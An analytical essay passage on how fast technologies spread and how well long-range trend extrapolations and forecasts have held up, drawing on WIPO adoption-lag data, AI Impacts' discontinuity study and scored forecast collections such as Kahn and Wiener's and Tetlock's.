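An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention anywhere and its arrival in a particular country. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, estimates the lag for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average is 41 years, but spindles for spinning cotton took 117 and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks took 2. Arrival does not mean mature use, since developing economies use the average technology only about 53 percent as intensively as rich ones.

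The paper's abstract reports a fall from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The second figure does not match the paper's results, which include only two technologies invented after 2000, third-generation (3G) networks at 7 years and 4G at 2. The average for all the technologies invented since 1950 is about 16 years, so the 15 probably describes that whole period. The average for the older technologies is about 55 years.

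The estimates depend on when record-keeping began. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the road in the 1890s, and their figures for the number in use begin in 2010. The average lag is 37 years, the time from 1973 to 2010, and it hardly differs between countries. They date the tractor to 1892 and find a median lag of 69 years, which is also the lag for countries near the top of the range. Counting 69 years from 1892 gives 1961, when the United Nations' main series of farm statistics begins. Many farmers had certainly bought tractors before then.

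### Is diffusion speeding up?

*How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of WIPO's 2026 report on technology diffusion, treats it as established that newer technologies diffuse faster. It relies partly on Christophe Van den Bulte's study of 31 electrical household goods that Americans began buying between 1923 and 1996. By the 1980s, going from limited use to near saturation took about half as long as it had in the middle of the century.

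Technologies can appear to be spreading faster than they used to because the slowest recent ones have not had time to finish. A technology invented in 2005 has had 21 years, so it cannot yet show a lag of 40. If technologies always took between 20 and 70 years to spread, with every length equally likely, the true average would be 45 years. A researcher in 2026 who averaged only the finished cases would find 45 years for technologies invented in 1950, but 33 for those invented in 1980, because only lags of up to 46 years would have had time to finish. For those invented in 2000 the average would be 23 years, and 88 percent of the technologies would be missing. The average lag would appear to have halved, even though the range of lags had stayed the same.

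All these studies leave out technologies that never spread, so their averages make the path to mature use look shorter and more certain than it was. Leaving out failures would not by itself create a trend, but the selection has probably changed over time. A weak product of 1850 left no statistics, while Greene and colleagues note that modern record-keeping also picks up minor products, and that the older technologies in their data may be more complex and more radical.

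The mix of technologies has changed as well. The foreword to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* compares the telegraph, which took decades to spread, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in a month. Engineers had to string telegraph wires across continents, whereas people could open ChatGPT on computers and networks they already had. Any comparison of an old system with a new product that runs on an existing system will show a large acceleration.

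The studies correct for some of this.

- Gross and colleagues make no correction. They admit that the cut-off may shorten the times for recent products, say that they did not consider failures, and ask for a larger sample before anyone confirms the trend.
- Greene and colleagues hold size, material use and lifetime constant, one at a time, and the trend survives each test. They also allow for the length of each record. They cannot include technologies that have not taken off, and they acknowledge that their data favour successes.
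- Fink and colleagues do not mention the cut-off, and they do not adjust for size or type. They drop 43 percent of their country estimates as implausible or imprecise, which for 4G leaves 32 countries, all of which had it within about four years.

Elsewhere in its 2026 report, WIPO does guard against the same problem. It left some data out of a chart of how quickly inventors cite foreign patents because the citation records are cut short.

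Two choices by Greene and colleagues affect their estimate in opposite directions. They fitted curves to unfinished records, which tends to put the ceiling too low, so that growth looks nearly complete and therefore fast. They also discarded every record with a k above 1, meaning any that went from 10 to 90 percent in less than 4.4 years. Most such records are probably noise, but if some recent products really did spread that fast, the trend is steeper than they report.

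Fink and colleagues' starting dates also make the newest technologies look faster. They count solar power from the laboratory cell of 1954, but mobile networks from their public launch, such as 3G in Japan in 2001, after engineers had worked on it for years. A network generation is also an upgrade, and operators could often install the new equipment on towers they already owned.

Comparing technologies that do similar jobs is a fairer test. Fink and colleagues did not group their results this way, but their average lags allow the comparison.

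| Job | Technology, year of invention and average lag in years |
|---|---|
| Making steel | Bessemer's process (1855) 66; electric furnace (1907) 48; oxygen furnace (1950) 14 |
| Sending messages | Telegraph (1835) 51; telephone (1876) 51; mobile phone (1973) 14 |
| Moving freight | Railway (1825) 75; lorry (1885) 38; aeroplane (1903) 41 |
| Supplying electricity | Electricity in general (1882) 49; solar (1954) 56; wind (1978) 23 |

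Steel is the best evidence for a real acceleration. Steelworks are large and expensive in every period, so a shift towards small gadgets cannot explain why the lag fell from 66 years to 14, though the two figures cover somewhat different groups of countries. The cut-off in the data cannot explain the mobile phone's short lag either. Fifty years was enough time for a long lag to appear, yet almost every country in the data had the phone within 19 years. Freight and electricity provide much weaker evidence. The lag was no shorter for the aeroplane than for the lorry, and solar power took longer to arrive than electricity itself.

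Among technologies invented before 1990, which had at least three decades to spread, Fink and colleagues still find that the lag falls by about 0.9 percent for each later year of invention, or 60 percent over a century. For technologies invented after 1990 the rate is 5.7 percent a year, but that figure deserves little weight because it rests on three generations of mobile network and 90 country estimates.

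Technologies probably reach other countries sooner than they did in the nineteenth century, and household goods probably spread through homes faster. There is much weaker evidence that the total time from laboratory to mature use has shortened. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend in the length of the early phase, and they cite earlier studies on both sides. WIPO's chapter traces the acceleration in household goods to higher incomes, low unemployment and changes in population, among other things. If that is right, the acceleration could stop or reverse when those conditions change.

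### What today's laboratories can show about 2126

Gross and colleagues found that technologies took 20 to 70 years from first demonstration to widespread use. If that range still holds in the next century, a technology that takes 70 years must be first demonstrated by 2056 to be in wide use in 2126, and one that takes 20 years by 2106. The deadline is 2094 for their median of 32 years, and 2072 for the rougher estimate of 54 years to mature use.

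Researchers therefore have 30 to 80 years to demonstrate something nobody has made yet and still have it in ordinary use by 2126. For 2046 they have almost no time, and for 2226 they have 130 to 180 years.

The past century gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Of the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, only the car and the cathode-ray television had a first demonstration before 1926, by their dating. Of the 31 that Fink and colleagues studied, 18 did. Someone who inspected every laboratory in the world in 1926 would have found 15 percent of the first list and 58 percent of the second. Neither list is a fair sample of what people use now. The longer one includes the telegraph and the mechanical spindle. These count toward the 58 percent, but knowing about them in 1926 would have revealed little about life in 2026. The shorter one dates wind power to 1957, although Danes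 were generating electricity from wind in the 1890s.

If diffusion is accelerating, forecasting a century ahead becomes harder. With a ten-year lag, a technology first demonstrated as late as 2116 could be in wide use by 2126, so current research would be an even less reliable guide to the technologies of that year. The seven histories also suggest that even existing demonstrations are unreliable clues. Researchers neglected penicillin for a decade before the Oxford group revived it, and few people who saw the wooden computer mouse in 1964 would have predicted its wide use.

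### What would settle whether lags are shrinking

The most useful evidence would be a list of new technologies drawn up at the time, including those that later failed. The trade magazine now called *R&D World* provides one such list. It has honoured a hundred new products every year since 1963, and its judges could not know which would last. Researchers could trace what became of each product. Because the products were already on sale, this would measure time from first paying use, and researchers would need to find the date of the first working prototype separately.

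A simple way to correct for the cut-off is to measure what share of each year's products reached a fixed level of use within 25 years, instead of averaging the lags of finished cases. Every product from 2001 or earlier has had its 25 years, so the comparison is fair across four decades. Medical statisticians use a more efficient method, counting patients who are still alive when a trial ends as having survived at least that long. Researchers could treat technologies that haven't yet spread the same way.

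The comparison would also have to separate heavy equipment from small devices. If the share that succeeds within 25 years has risen for aircraft, power stations and medicines as well as for electronics, the lags have shrunk. If it has risen only for electronics, or only in the total, people are mostly inventing more of the kinds of things that always spread quickly.

Testing whether later products spread faster than early ones would not take a large sample. Suppose 30 percent of early products and 50 percent of later ones spread within 25 years. With 100 products in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the 20-point gap would be clear. Separating heavy equipment from small devices would take perhaps twice as many products. Gross and colleagues had 13 technologies, only four of them from after 1970.

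## Whether trends last long enough to extrapolate

A curve fitted to a finished record shows when growth stopped, but a forecaster has to judge from an unfinished record whether growth will continue. The best-known attempt to do this concerns how fast people and their machines can travel.

### The speed curve

In 1953 officers at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against the year. G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, described the chart in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). People walk at 4 miles an hour and ride at about 30. Trains went from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to a reported 128 in 1905, and aeroplanes from 30 in 1903 to the speed of sound in 1947. The speed of each kind of vehicle levelled off, but by then a faster kind had appeared, so the overall record rose ever more steeply. By Stine's account,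 the officers predicted that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape the Earth soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped the Earth in January 1959.

The evidence for this success is thin. Stine was writing more than three years after Sputnik. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (2009) adds a forecast of the Moon landing, but takes it from a later book by Damien Broderick. Experts' forecasts also improved quickly without the curve. According to the introduction to Stine's essay, *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion in early 1958 and put the first trip to the Moon in the 1990s, then two years later put it between 1967 and 1969.

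Stine then extended the curve. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line for speed still bent upwards. Growth that fast can reach infinity on a definite date. If speed takes 100 years to double, then 50, then 25, and so on, it doubles infinitely many times within 200 years. Stine put the date at 1982, when crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds", and he assumed that a scientific breakthrough would make this possible. According to his energy curve, one person would control the Sun's entire output by 1981. The average American used about 11 kilowatts that year, and the Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^23 kilowatts.

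Broderick (1997), in an extract from his book *The Spike*, lowers Stine's forecast to 99.99 percent of the speed of light, since nothing material can go faster than light. A 100-ton ship at that speed would carry about 6 × 10^23 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what the world now uses in a thousand years. His main objection is that Stine joined the histories of four or five unrelated kinds of vehicle, so the curve had no single cause that could keep it going.

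### When the speed records stopped

The crew of Apollo 10 set the record for human speed, 24,791 miles an hour, on 26 May 1969, thirteen years before Stine's date, and the record still stands. collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026) reports that the four astronauts who flew round the Moon in April 2026 came back at 24,664 miles an hour. According to IFLScience, they had expected to beat the record, but NASA chose a gentler re-entry to spare the heat shield.

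The two speeds are close because gravity sets them. Anything that falls to the Earth from as far away as the Moon arrives at nearly the escape speed, about 25,000 miles an hour. To go much faster, a crew would have to come back from farther away or burn more propellant. Under the rocket equation, doubling the gain in speed squares the ratio of starting mass to final mass. A kerosene rocket that needs a ratio of 42 to escape the Earth would need about 1,800 to go twice as fast and about 3 million to go four times as fast.

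In the 1960s American engineers ran a successor to the chemical rocket, the nuclear rocket engine, on test stands. Its exhaust speed of about 8 kilometres a second would have cut the ratio of 42 to about 4. The government cancelled the programme in 1973, when it no longer planned any journey that needed such an engine.

Aircraft stopped getting faster at about the same time. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), a study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, the speed record rose by 16 miles an hour each year until a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956, and by 129 a year after that. The record for jets has stood since 1976, when an American SR-71 flew at 2,193 miles an hour. Another fifty years of gains at 129 miles an hour a year would have brought it to more than 8,600.

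Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. At that speed its wings produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, against about seventeen for a jumbo jet, so it burned several times as much fuel per passenger. Extra speed also saves less time the faster a plane already flies. A 5,500-kilometre Atlantic crossing takes about 6 hours at an ordinary jet's speed and 2.6 hours at Concorde's, and doubling the speed again would save another 1.3 hours.

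Politics also played a part, since the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. In *thechnology*, an old mailing-list exchange, one writer argues that airliners would still be on the curve without the ban and the oil embargo. The reply is that exponential growth often ends at an unexpected barrier, and that it makes no difference whether the barrier is technical. The reply is right for forecasters, because knowing that a trend could have continued under other laws does not help them predict what the laws will be.

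Few people in the field expected the rise in speed to end. In 1967 the American engineer F. H. Clauser, quoted in *Conservatives*, complained that engineers always imagine a natural barrier ahead that will flatten the curve of progress. He was right about the past forecasts he was describing, including those of aircraft speed, but the human speed record stopped rising two years later.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

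An exponential curve looks the same as the early part of a logistic one, as *Technological forecasting*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, points out. The size of the difference follows from the formula for the S-curve. Write C for the ceiling and x for k(t − t0). Then

S-curve = C × e^x / (1 + e^x)

Long before the midpoint e^x is tiny, so the S-curve is almost equal to C × e^x, which is the matching exponential. Dividing one by the other gives

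S-curve / exponential = 1 / (1 + e^x) = 1 − (S-curve / C)

The shortfall therefore equals the fraction of the ceiling already reached. An S-curve is 1 percent below the exponential at 1 percent of its ceiling and 10 percent below at 10 percent. At 90 percent, it is at a tenth of the exponential's value. With the canals' k of 0.14 a year, going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling took 31 years. Over that time, an exponential forecast would have gone from slightly too high to ten times the actual value.

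Noisy data can hide a slowdown in growth even when a technology is already halfway to its ceiling. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as yearly changes in solar prices do. A ten-year average then has a standard error of 0.15/√10, or about 4.7 percentage points. In the ten years before its midpoint, the S-curve with a k of 0.14 grows at an average of 9.3 percent a year instead of 14. The gap is only one standard error, so it could easily be noise. A slowdown would show earlier in records that are much less noisy than prices, such as counts of canals.

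### Reactors, energy and chips

Early American nuclear reactors became cheaper as builders moved from demonstration plants to full-sized ones, and electricity companies ordering in the 1960s expected costs to keep falling. Instead, the construction cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, roughly quadrupled between plants begun in the mid-1960s and those begun in the mid-1970s. Safety rules changed while plants were under construction, and the designs became larger and harder to build. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion.

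Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Nuclear electricity became two to three times as expensive, while solar modules fell in price by a factor of 2,330. Farmer and Lafond think trends do break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting fail. They based this view on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, which excludes nuclear power.

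Energy use per person also stopped following its trend. The average American used energy at a rate of about 7 kilowatts in 1949 and nearly 12 in 1973, a rise of 2 percent a year. At that pace the figure would have reached about 33 kilowatts in 2023, but it was about 9. Oil became expensive in the 1970s, machines became more efficient and some heavy industry moved abroad. Americans still travel farther and heat larger homes than they did in 1973, so a forecast that used energy as a measure of what people would be able to do would have been wrong even about the direction of change.

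In the 1970s Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist working near Vienna, found that the shares of the world's energy supplied by wood, coal, oil and gas had followed S-curves since the middle of the nineteenth century, with surprisingly little disturbance from wars and depressions. On an S-curve the logarithm of share / (1 − share) follows a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. Coal supplied a little over half of the world's energy in 1920 and about a quarter in 1970. A line through those two points on that logarithmic scale gives 9 percent for 2020, but coal still supplied about a quarter. Marchetti also projected that gas would be the leading fuel of the early twenty-first century, though it remains behind oil and coal. The pattern had lasted for more than a century, but it failed within a few decades as China industrialised on coal and Western countries stopped ordering reactors.

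Different parts of a single trend in chips broke down at different times. The physicist Carver Mead worked out in the late 1960s that smaller transistors would be faster, cheaper and use less power. The heat a transistor gives off is proportional to the product of its capacitance, the square of the voltage, and the number of times it switches per second. If everything shrinks to 0.7 of its size, the capacitance and voltage each fall to 0.7 of their previous values, while the switching speed can rise by a factor of 1.4. The heat per transistor then falls by half (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4), and so does the area, so the chip runs faster and gets no hotter.

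Around 2005 this stopped working. Below a certain voltage transistors leak too much current even when they are off, so designers could not keep lowering it. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink puts the same heat per transistor into half the area, and the chip overheats unless it stops getting faster. Intel's fastest processors had gone from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3,800 in 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate they would have reached nearly 8 million megahertz by 2026, but the fastest desktop chips run at about 6,000.

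Transistors kept shrinking, though more slowly, and in 2015 Intel said that each doubling was taking two and a half years instead of two. Many experts had predicted the end of the shrinking far too early. The Technium lists IBM scientists who gave it ten more years in 1978 and again in 1988, and Moore himself, who expected it to stop at a size that the industry passed in 1997. Moore did correctly foresee that silicon wafers would not keep growing as fast as the number of components. He calculated in 1975 that at that rate they would be nearly two metres across by 2000, but they reached only 30 centimetres.

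### Sudden jumps

Trends can also break upwards. AI Impacts looked for technologies that had suddenly got far ahead of their trends, to learn whether AI might do the same. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it began with around ninety suggestions and eventually studied 38 trends in detail. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5 and ended up 95 years ahead of its trend.

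*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists 63 events that put at least one trend ten years or more ahead of where past progress would have put it. In many cases the earlier trend was too ragged to say what should have come next. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first missile able to cross an ocean. Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

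AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its counts are closer to an upper limit than to a fair estimate. Nine of the ten large jumps happened between 1858 and 1987. Across 38 trends, that is about one jump per century for every five trends, or somewhat more, because some of the trends don't cover the whole period. So even among these trends, most would go a century without a clear jump of this size.

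The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in warship size. But warships had been growing along a curve like Stine's, one that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Grace does not know why the ship appeared just as the curve was approaching infinity, but ship sizes behaved much as human speed did a century later.

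Some jumps could have been foreseen by following the right trend. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners, and aeroplanes improved every year while liners hardly did. The record for crossing the Atlantic was unaffected until 1919, when an aeroplane flew the necessary 1,600 miles without stopping and raised the record speed about fourfold. A forecaster could have seen this coming from the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by extending the record for Atlantic crossings.

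Other upward breaks changed the rate of improvement. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of 1986 and 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year after them. According to The Technium, Larry Roberts, who designed the forerunner of the internet, found that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until about 1993 and every 12 months afterwards. He credits optical fibre and deregulation in the United States. Commercial pressure can also change the rate. IBM raised the density of its hard disks by about 25 percent a year until competitors overtook it, and in 1990 it set a new target of 60 percent a year.

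### Electronic components, year by year

Even a smooth trend may consist of steps up close. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, collected 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors. For each attribute, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they took the level that only the best 1 percent of each year's new products reached. They counted a rise in the record of more than about 26 percent in a year as a substantial advance.

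They looked closely at 29 hand-picked attributes and found 63 episodes of substantial advance, of which 49 (77.8 percent) lasted a single year. On average, 79.3 percent of the total improvement over the three years starting with an advance came in the first year.

The 77.8 percent figure mostly reflects how rare substantial advances are. In a wider set of 204 attributes, they occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 percent. If they came at random at that rate, about 89 percent of episodes would last one year. The 79.3 percent figure is high partly because the calculation includes only three-year periods that start with a substantial advance.

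M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict which attributes would make a substantial advance in a given year, using only earlier data. One model used four facts about each attribute's record. A second added twenty facts about the market, including how many products and manufacturers there were and how the typical product was changing. They scored each model by how often it gave an attribute that advanced a higher rank than one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the market data lowered the score by 0.042 on average and made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. The simpler model was not good either, scoring 0.54 in 2009 and 0.62 in 2016.

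The market data lacked prices and sales, which might have improved the predictions, and the study covers only electronics. Still, with data on 1.74 million products, the models could barely predict the next year's advances. This unpredictability matters less for long trends. If an attribute has an 11 percent chance of a substantial advance each year, it has about a 31 percent chance of going ten years without one, but only about a 3 percent chance of going thirty. A short record can easily miss every advance, or include two and exaggerate the pace, while a long record averages them out.

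### Whether a new technology takes over

People who trust long trends reply that when one technology levels off, a new one takes over and the larger trend continues. The Technium's example is Ray Kurzweil's chart of how many calculations a second $1,000 will buy. The number rises exponentially for 109 years through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and it had already been rising for about 65 years when Moore noticed his law. Ayres (2006), in *Turning Point*, gives a simpler reason to expect trends to continue, which is that the economy has a great deal of inertia. He had used this argument himself to defend curves of this kind.

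The trend toward cheaper computing has held up well. When clock speeds stalled around 2005, manufacturers put several processors on one chip and moved heavy work to graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once, and the cost of a calculation kept falling. The rate of decline has changed, so the record better supports a forecast that computing will get much cheaper than a forecast of any particular rate.

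The human speed record passed from horses to trains, aeroplanes and rockets, but nothing has taken over from the rocket since 1969. Extrapolating the growth of railways would have failed too. The American network roughly doubled every decade in the late nineteenth century and had about 260,000 kilometres of line in 1890. Another century of doubling would have produced more than 250 million kilometres, but in 1990 the network had fewer than 400,000. The distance people travelled did keep growing every year, as cars and aeroplanes took over from railways.

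The Technium attributes the difference to size. Chips, disks and fibres improve by getting smaller, which takes less energy, whereas faster or larger vehicles need more. This is partly right, since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. But the same essay claims solar panels were not improving exponentially, although their price had been falling by about 10 percent a year since 1980. The number of uses probably matters as much as size. People find new uses for calculation whenever it gets cheaper, whereas few passengers will pay much to cross the Atlantic in one hour instead of two.

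### Signs that a trend is about to break

Since the data alone rarely show that a trend is about to end, a forecaster has to look at what the trend depends on. The most reliable check is to count the doublings left before a known physical limit, such as Landauer's limit, and convert that number into years. This check doesn't help when a trend stops far short of the limit, as aircraft speed did.

An earlier warning that a trend may end is that each step takes more of something than the last, such as propellant or research effort. The trend can then continue only as long as somebody supplies the increase. Chip makers have needed ever more researchers to keep to Moore's law, and by 1969 crewed spaceflight had already cost a great deal of money.

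Trends can also contradict one another, and then at least one must break. Stine's curves had this problem in 1961, because several of them reached infinity within a few decades on a planet of fixed size. He noticed that they did so at about the same time and took it as a sign that something enormous was coming.

Finally, a trend close to a ceiling continues only if a successor technology already works and somebody wants to buy it. The nuclear rocket worked but had no buyer. Kurzweil's chart shows about one new kind of machine every 22 years, so extending it to 2126 assumes four or five more. Given how long technologies take to mature, researchers have probably already demonstrated the next one and perhaps the one after it, but the rest may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

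## How forecasts made 10 to 50 years ahead turned out

Single forecasts such as Stine's prove little, because it is easy to pick a famous hit or a famous miss. Several people have instead scored whole collections of old forecasts, using a set rule for what counts as right. For forecasts made ten or more years ahead, the share they report as correct ranges from 3 to 86 percent. Forecasters differ in skill, but much of this range comes from which forecasts the scorers collected and how strictly they interpreted them.

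### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities mark each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 meaning that it might still happen. Albright accepted a forecast if its average mark was 2 or lower.

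About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. In computing and communications about 80 percent did, but in every other field fewer than about half did. The judges gave their best marks to cheap, high-capacity communication using satellites, lasers and "light pipes", to the widespread use of computers in business, and to satellites that broadcast to homes. Kahn and Wiener thus foresaw the use of lasers in communications, which Bell Labs' patent lawyers had missed. The worst marks went to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

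Albright attributes the difference to trends. In 1967 computing and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper, so forecasters could extend those trends. This is probably right, but it would have been hard to use as advice in 1967, because aircraft and spacecraft had also improved steadily for decades, yet the record for human speed stopped rising two years later.

Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. That statement is ambiguous, but they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even bets give or take a factor of five, meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have given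 the forecasts on the main list probabilities above 83 percent.

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, shows how much this matters. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all the forecasts, so that lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each forecast 90 percent and 45 came true, they score

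0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

On this reading, readers in 1967 would have done better to give every forecast a 50 percent chance, which would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener might have objected, since they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### Within 30 percent of the date

Albright's judges checked only whether something had happened by 2000. Open Philanthropy paid for a stricter test, which checked when each event happened. That study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), drew 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*, *Limits to Growth* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. Researchers found enough evidence to check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date.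 For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37 percent, while economic forecasts did worst, at 18 percent. *The Year 2000* succeeded on 12 of 32, or 38 percent, somewhat below the 45 percent that Albright's judges gave its list.

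| Method | Documents | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 3 | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 1 | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 5 | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 4 | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from one document, a 1964 study by RAND that used its Delphi method, so the table is limited evidence for Mullins's conclusion that trends predict better than experts. Results for the three documents that extended measured trends range from 20 percent for a report on farming to 68 percent for a NASA report on space. That range is about as wide as the range across all the methods in the table, so the subject may matter more than the method.

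Mullins also found that accuracy did not fall with distance. Forecasts made ten years ahead succeeded 34 percent of the time, those made 11 to 20 years ahead 33 percent, and those made more than 20 years ahead 36 percent. However, the allowed error grows with the horizon, from three years either way at ten years to nine at thirty. Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time, assuming an event could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. On the same assumption, a guess would succeed 12 percent of the time at ten years, where the window covers 7 of the 59 years, and 32 percent at thirty, where it covers 19. The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, but the longest ones did hardly better.

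This baseline is crude, and Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find it convincing. In an earlier study by the same firm, Fye and colleagues (2013) applied the 30 percent rule to technology forecasts. They found that 38 or 39 percent succeeded at horizons of up to ten years but only 14 percent beyond that, according to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018).

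Two of Mullins's other conclusions go further than the data. One is that all seven methods beat a random guess. Expert opinion scored 17 percent in the final sample, below the 21 percent for guessing, and the test could show only whether a method was worse than guessing, not whether it was better. The other is that forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins could measure the error in the date only for the 236 of 423 forecasts in the final sample whose events had happened. Leaving out technologies that still haven't arrived, all of which are late, makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

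### When a technology counts as having arrived

The highest score from a published study is 0.76 out of 1, reported by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts they knew something about, from 0 for not true at all to 1 for entirely true. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and vehicles, which fits Albright's result.

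The scoring rule helps to explain the high figure. A technology counted if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it even experimentally. Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements and replaced hedges such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" with a plain statement that the technology would exist. Some forecasts were easy, such as one that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. The Osprey, a military transport that does so, had first flown in 1989. Most of the scientists gave that forecast half marks.

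They chose this rule because armies often don't buy a new weapon in quantity until a war requires it. The rule is a better test than counting sales for judging what a civilisation will be able to do. But a score of 0.76 is a weak guide to how widely people will use a technology, and the scientists gave their marks two years before 2020.

Kott and Perconti also describe a study in which researchers in 1981 wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the predictions had proved correct. Tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence of skill.

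### Bombs and borders 25 years ahead

The best-designed of these tests concerns politics. The forecasters gave probabilities, and the questions had mostly clear answers, which is rare among old forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely various countries were to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997 the questions also covered changes to national borders. The last answers came due in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

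The results for nuclear weapons look very good. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up paper, reports that the 25-year forecasts scored 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on the ranking score M'Hamdi and Jeong used for electronic components, where 0.5 is guessing. M'Hamdi and Jeong's models scored only about 0.6 one year ahead. On borders, the specialists did no better than the generalists, and even the five-year forecasts scored just 0.86.

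Part of this success comes from the choice of questions. Tetlock and colleagues picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they remark that nobody needed genius to see that Pakistan was likelier than Ireland to build a bomb. They also acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think. As evidence about technology, the result covers only the spread of something already invented. Nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, and the forecasters had to judge only which countries would get them next.

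Long-range forecasters also have to combine yearly risks correctly. If an event has a 1 percent chance each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − 0.99^T, which is 22 percent over 25 years and 63 percent over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts: adding the yearly figures, which gives 100 percent for the century, and averaging them, which gives 1 percent. A forecaster who used either one could be badly wrong about the century even with exactly the right yearly estimate.

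### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they are not famous for their forecasts. The research firm Arb scored predictions for him from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, so the accuracy of their predictions played no direct part in the choice. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss.

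Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the counts for predictions made at least thirty years ahead. His percentages leave out the ambiguous cases, which the last column below counts as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
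| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
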